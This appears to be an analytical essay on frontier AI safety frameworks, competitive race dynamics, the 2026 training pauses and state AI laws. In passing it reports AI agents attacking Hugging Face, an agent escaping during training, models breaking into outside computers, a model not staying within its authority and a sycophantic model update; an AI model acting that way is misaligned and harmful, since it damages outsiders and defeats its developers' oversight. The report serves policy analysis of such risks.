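OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to such harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too. A staff group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

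After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added more checks, including at the stage where the breach happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before staff may use a new model for practical work and another before customers may use it. The company now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation.

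Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace one of the few experts able to design a new one. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, especially research on AI. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although hacking was involved in the worst accidents of 2026.

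Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and does a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, and have to explain whether the benefits to the world justify them. This is the right question, but both executives work for a company that earns money if the answer is yes.

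The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation of people. A company committee must approve a safety case before the company releases a model that crosses one of these thresholds.

None of the three companies gives a number for the risk it would tolerate. Aviation regulators set one for catastrophic failures, whereas DeepMind requires only that the risk be "acceptable". Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its reports would quantify risk, but its policy sets no level at which it would have to stop. A number would be hard to check, because nobody has failure rates for AI catastrophes. Without one, though, outsiders can rarely show that a company has accepted too much risk.

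Even the more specific rules leave room for argument. In February 2026, safety experts said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had written the rule, and it also interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) returned to the dispute in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked by themselves for days.

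A high rating does not forbid release either. On 1 September OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it with stronger safeguards. In November the company gave a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted security researchers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had already found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker has begun to fix them. Finding such flaws is a good reason to let some people use a dangerous model, but limiting the number of users helps less against an agent that escapes.

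### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its first policy, in 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it did not have them. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. It told Business Insider that its reasons included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

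The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

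Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then delay as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then have to match their safeguards.

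These conditions are already relevant. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. But Anthropic would find it hard to claim that no rival is close, since Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models that same month. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic has therefore promised nothing for the situation in which a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage, a close race against a company with weak safeguards.

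OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that the adjustment does not increase the overall risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

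These clauses make some sense, because if anyone can already download a model that helps people build weapons, withholding an equally capable one prevents little harm. But every company can make the same argument. If five developers each add a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that four-fifths of the danger comes from the others, yet together they create a risk of almost 5 per cent. Anthropic partly guards against this. If it relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards.

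Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, but any company can do that without a policy. The old pledge was useful because competitors and the public could plan around it, and Anthropic withdrew it when competition made it more likely to matter.

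### Why each company takes more risk than it would alone

In an invented example, two companies share a market worth 100. If both are careful or both rush, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other 20. Each company that rushes has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident so bad that the government closes the market to both. The first company can then expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
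|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 18 |
| It rushes | 72 | 40.5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by rushing. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and get 40.5 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. A company with no rival would be careful, because rushing would gain it nothing and put 10 per cent of its income at risk.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model of such a race. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

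Suppose two teams know that one leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the other team has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe. If *e* is 0.4, its safety level can be no higher than 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the chance is 80 per cent. A leader without competitors would choose perfect safety in every case.

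Armstrong and his colleagues found that the race can become more dangerous when more teams join and, surprisingly, when teams know about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The danger is lower for ordinary products than in the model, because several AI companies can make money at once and most accidents hurt the company responsible more than its rivals. The model fits better if the companies think that whoever first builds superintelligence will win everything.

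Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can escape such traps more easily than talk of an arms race suggests. They listed five conditions that help: companies trust one another to cooperate, gain more when all of them cooperate, lose less if they are careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer more if everyone rushes. In the example above, reducing the faster company's share of the market from 80 to 54 would be enough to remove the trap. A company would then earn more by being careful than by rushing, whether its rival was careful (50 rather than 48.6) or rushed (41.4 rather than 40.5).

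They also recommended joint safety research and more outside oversight. Oversight is consistent with the finding about information if it reveals how careful a rival is but not how far it has got. An inspector will usually see both, so what the inspector may pass on matters a great deal.

### When outsiders bear the losses

The companies in the table lose money in an accident, but suppose that each accident also costs outsiders 300. If both companies rush, outsiders can expect to lose 60, which the companies don't include in their calculations. Cooperation between the companies would solve this problem only by luck, because they might agree on a level of risk that suits them both but is far too high for everyone else.

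Liability law can add the missing cost to the calculation. If a company must pay 300 for an accident it causes, rushing costs it another 30 on average. Its expected profit from rushing would then be 42 against a careful rival and 10.5 against a rushing one, so being careful would be more profitable in both cases. This works only if the company can pay. If it has just 100 to lose, the expected cost falls to 10 and rushing is again more profitable. In this example, liability makes a company careful only if its assets exceed 225. A large AI developer could pay for the damage from many hacks, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

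Governments could require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear reactors. A company that rushes a release would then pay premiums in advance, even if it could not afford the damages from an accident. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI agents have little loss history. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some ordinary business policies.

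In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests a way to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. When a small accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one, a court could make it pay extra damages for the larger risk. The Hugging Face breach might be such a case. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it could still prevent it. However, it would also have a stronger reason to conceal small accidents, so this approach would need effective reporting laws.

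### The pauses of 2026

The theory predicts that no company will slow down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026:

| Decision | Made public | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest run | 18 August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be rated Critical |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | 31 August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
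| OpenAI pauses training and tool use by its most capable models | Late September | An agent's escape during training |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority |
| Anthropic moves the start of its next model's training from November to January | 30 November | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

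The August pauses followed harm to outsiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. For models it meant to release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant amount of other research also had to wait for tougher security. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after the announcement.

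The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI had the resources to do this before the breach and might have recognised the need without an accident.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of caution before harm. The company had a finished model and a planned date, but cancelled the release when it found a fault during its own testing. It had earlier launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its experts' unease, though those test results were more ambiguous. However, OpenAI made the Astra decision under much closer public attention, two months after the worst accident in its history.

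Anthropic had also held back a model before any of these accidents became public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. During part of that time, Anthropic's models were already breaking into outside computers in tests, which delaying release could not prevent.

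On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of building a new model. It wants to use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

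Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, it had already listed a delay of more than a month among the business risks in a document for investors. Meanwhile, it released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares to the public. The article concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so some delay probably did happen. But it is too pessimistic about outside checks. Anthropic has let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and a reviewer with that access could confirm the dates.

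METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make

2 × (52 − 6) / 52 ≈ 1.8

times as much progress in a year as it had made in the year before. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a real sacrifice in the race, but it does little to slow the technology.

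### The argument over pacing

In July, more than 1,000 people at AI companies, including Amodei, signed a public letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). That option would have to be prepared in advance, because companies cannot agree during an emergency on how to verify a pause.

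In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. He does not want to stop development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

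Altman supported the proposal, but a few days later he criticised companies for saying that "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible". Financial Express notes that he named nobody. The description fits both Anthropic's promises and the exception in OpenAI's own framework. Altman was right that a company should act responsibly whatever others do, and OpenAI's decision to pause alone in September gives his criticism some weight. By November, however, OpenAI was citing the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

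Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the conflict between speed and safety "a false choice", saying a company could have both. He has a point in the long run, since Cruise's rush to expand left it with no business. But safety measures slow development in the short run. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for training, the same computers can do about 17 per cent less training. Nvidia sells those computers, so it would probably lose money if AI development slowed.

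Others suspect the motives of companies that ask for restrictions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Anthropic's shares also rose by almost 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is little evidence of the delay's effect. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with a proposal that would slow the richest developers first. Whatever Amodei's motives, lawmakers can protect small companies by applying the rules only to frontier models.

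*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the law would block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days. This gap fits the payoff table, because a company can accept a much longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

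Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that its racing encourages others to race too. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, getting the whole industry to copy them would not justify the extra competition.

The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and by other tests. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but two models can predict text equally well when only one has learned to hack. Sharing such scores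 would also let each company see how far behind it was. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, unless the limits are binding.

### What the accord and the state laws enforce

President Trump rejected new rules in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

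California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company still chooses what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold its shares. Anthropic and OpenAI address the law's requirements in documents separate from their wider frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and says it applies only the relevant parts of its wider approach, so a breach of the wider framework may not break the law.

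New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The earlier version would have let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough, while the final one mainly requires the company to be open about its own decision.

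Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside assessors but need not hire an auditor. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required an annual independent audit. How much an audit law achieves depends on what the auditor has to check. Anthropic already plans to have an outsider review its compliance about once a year, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an auditor could confirm that the right executives had signed a risk report on time, even if they had approved a model that was far too dangerous. To test the decision itself, the auditor would need access to the model, a standard for how much risk is too much, and somebody with the power to stop the release.
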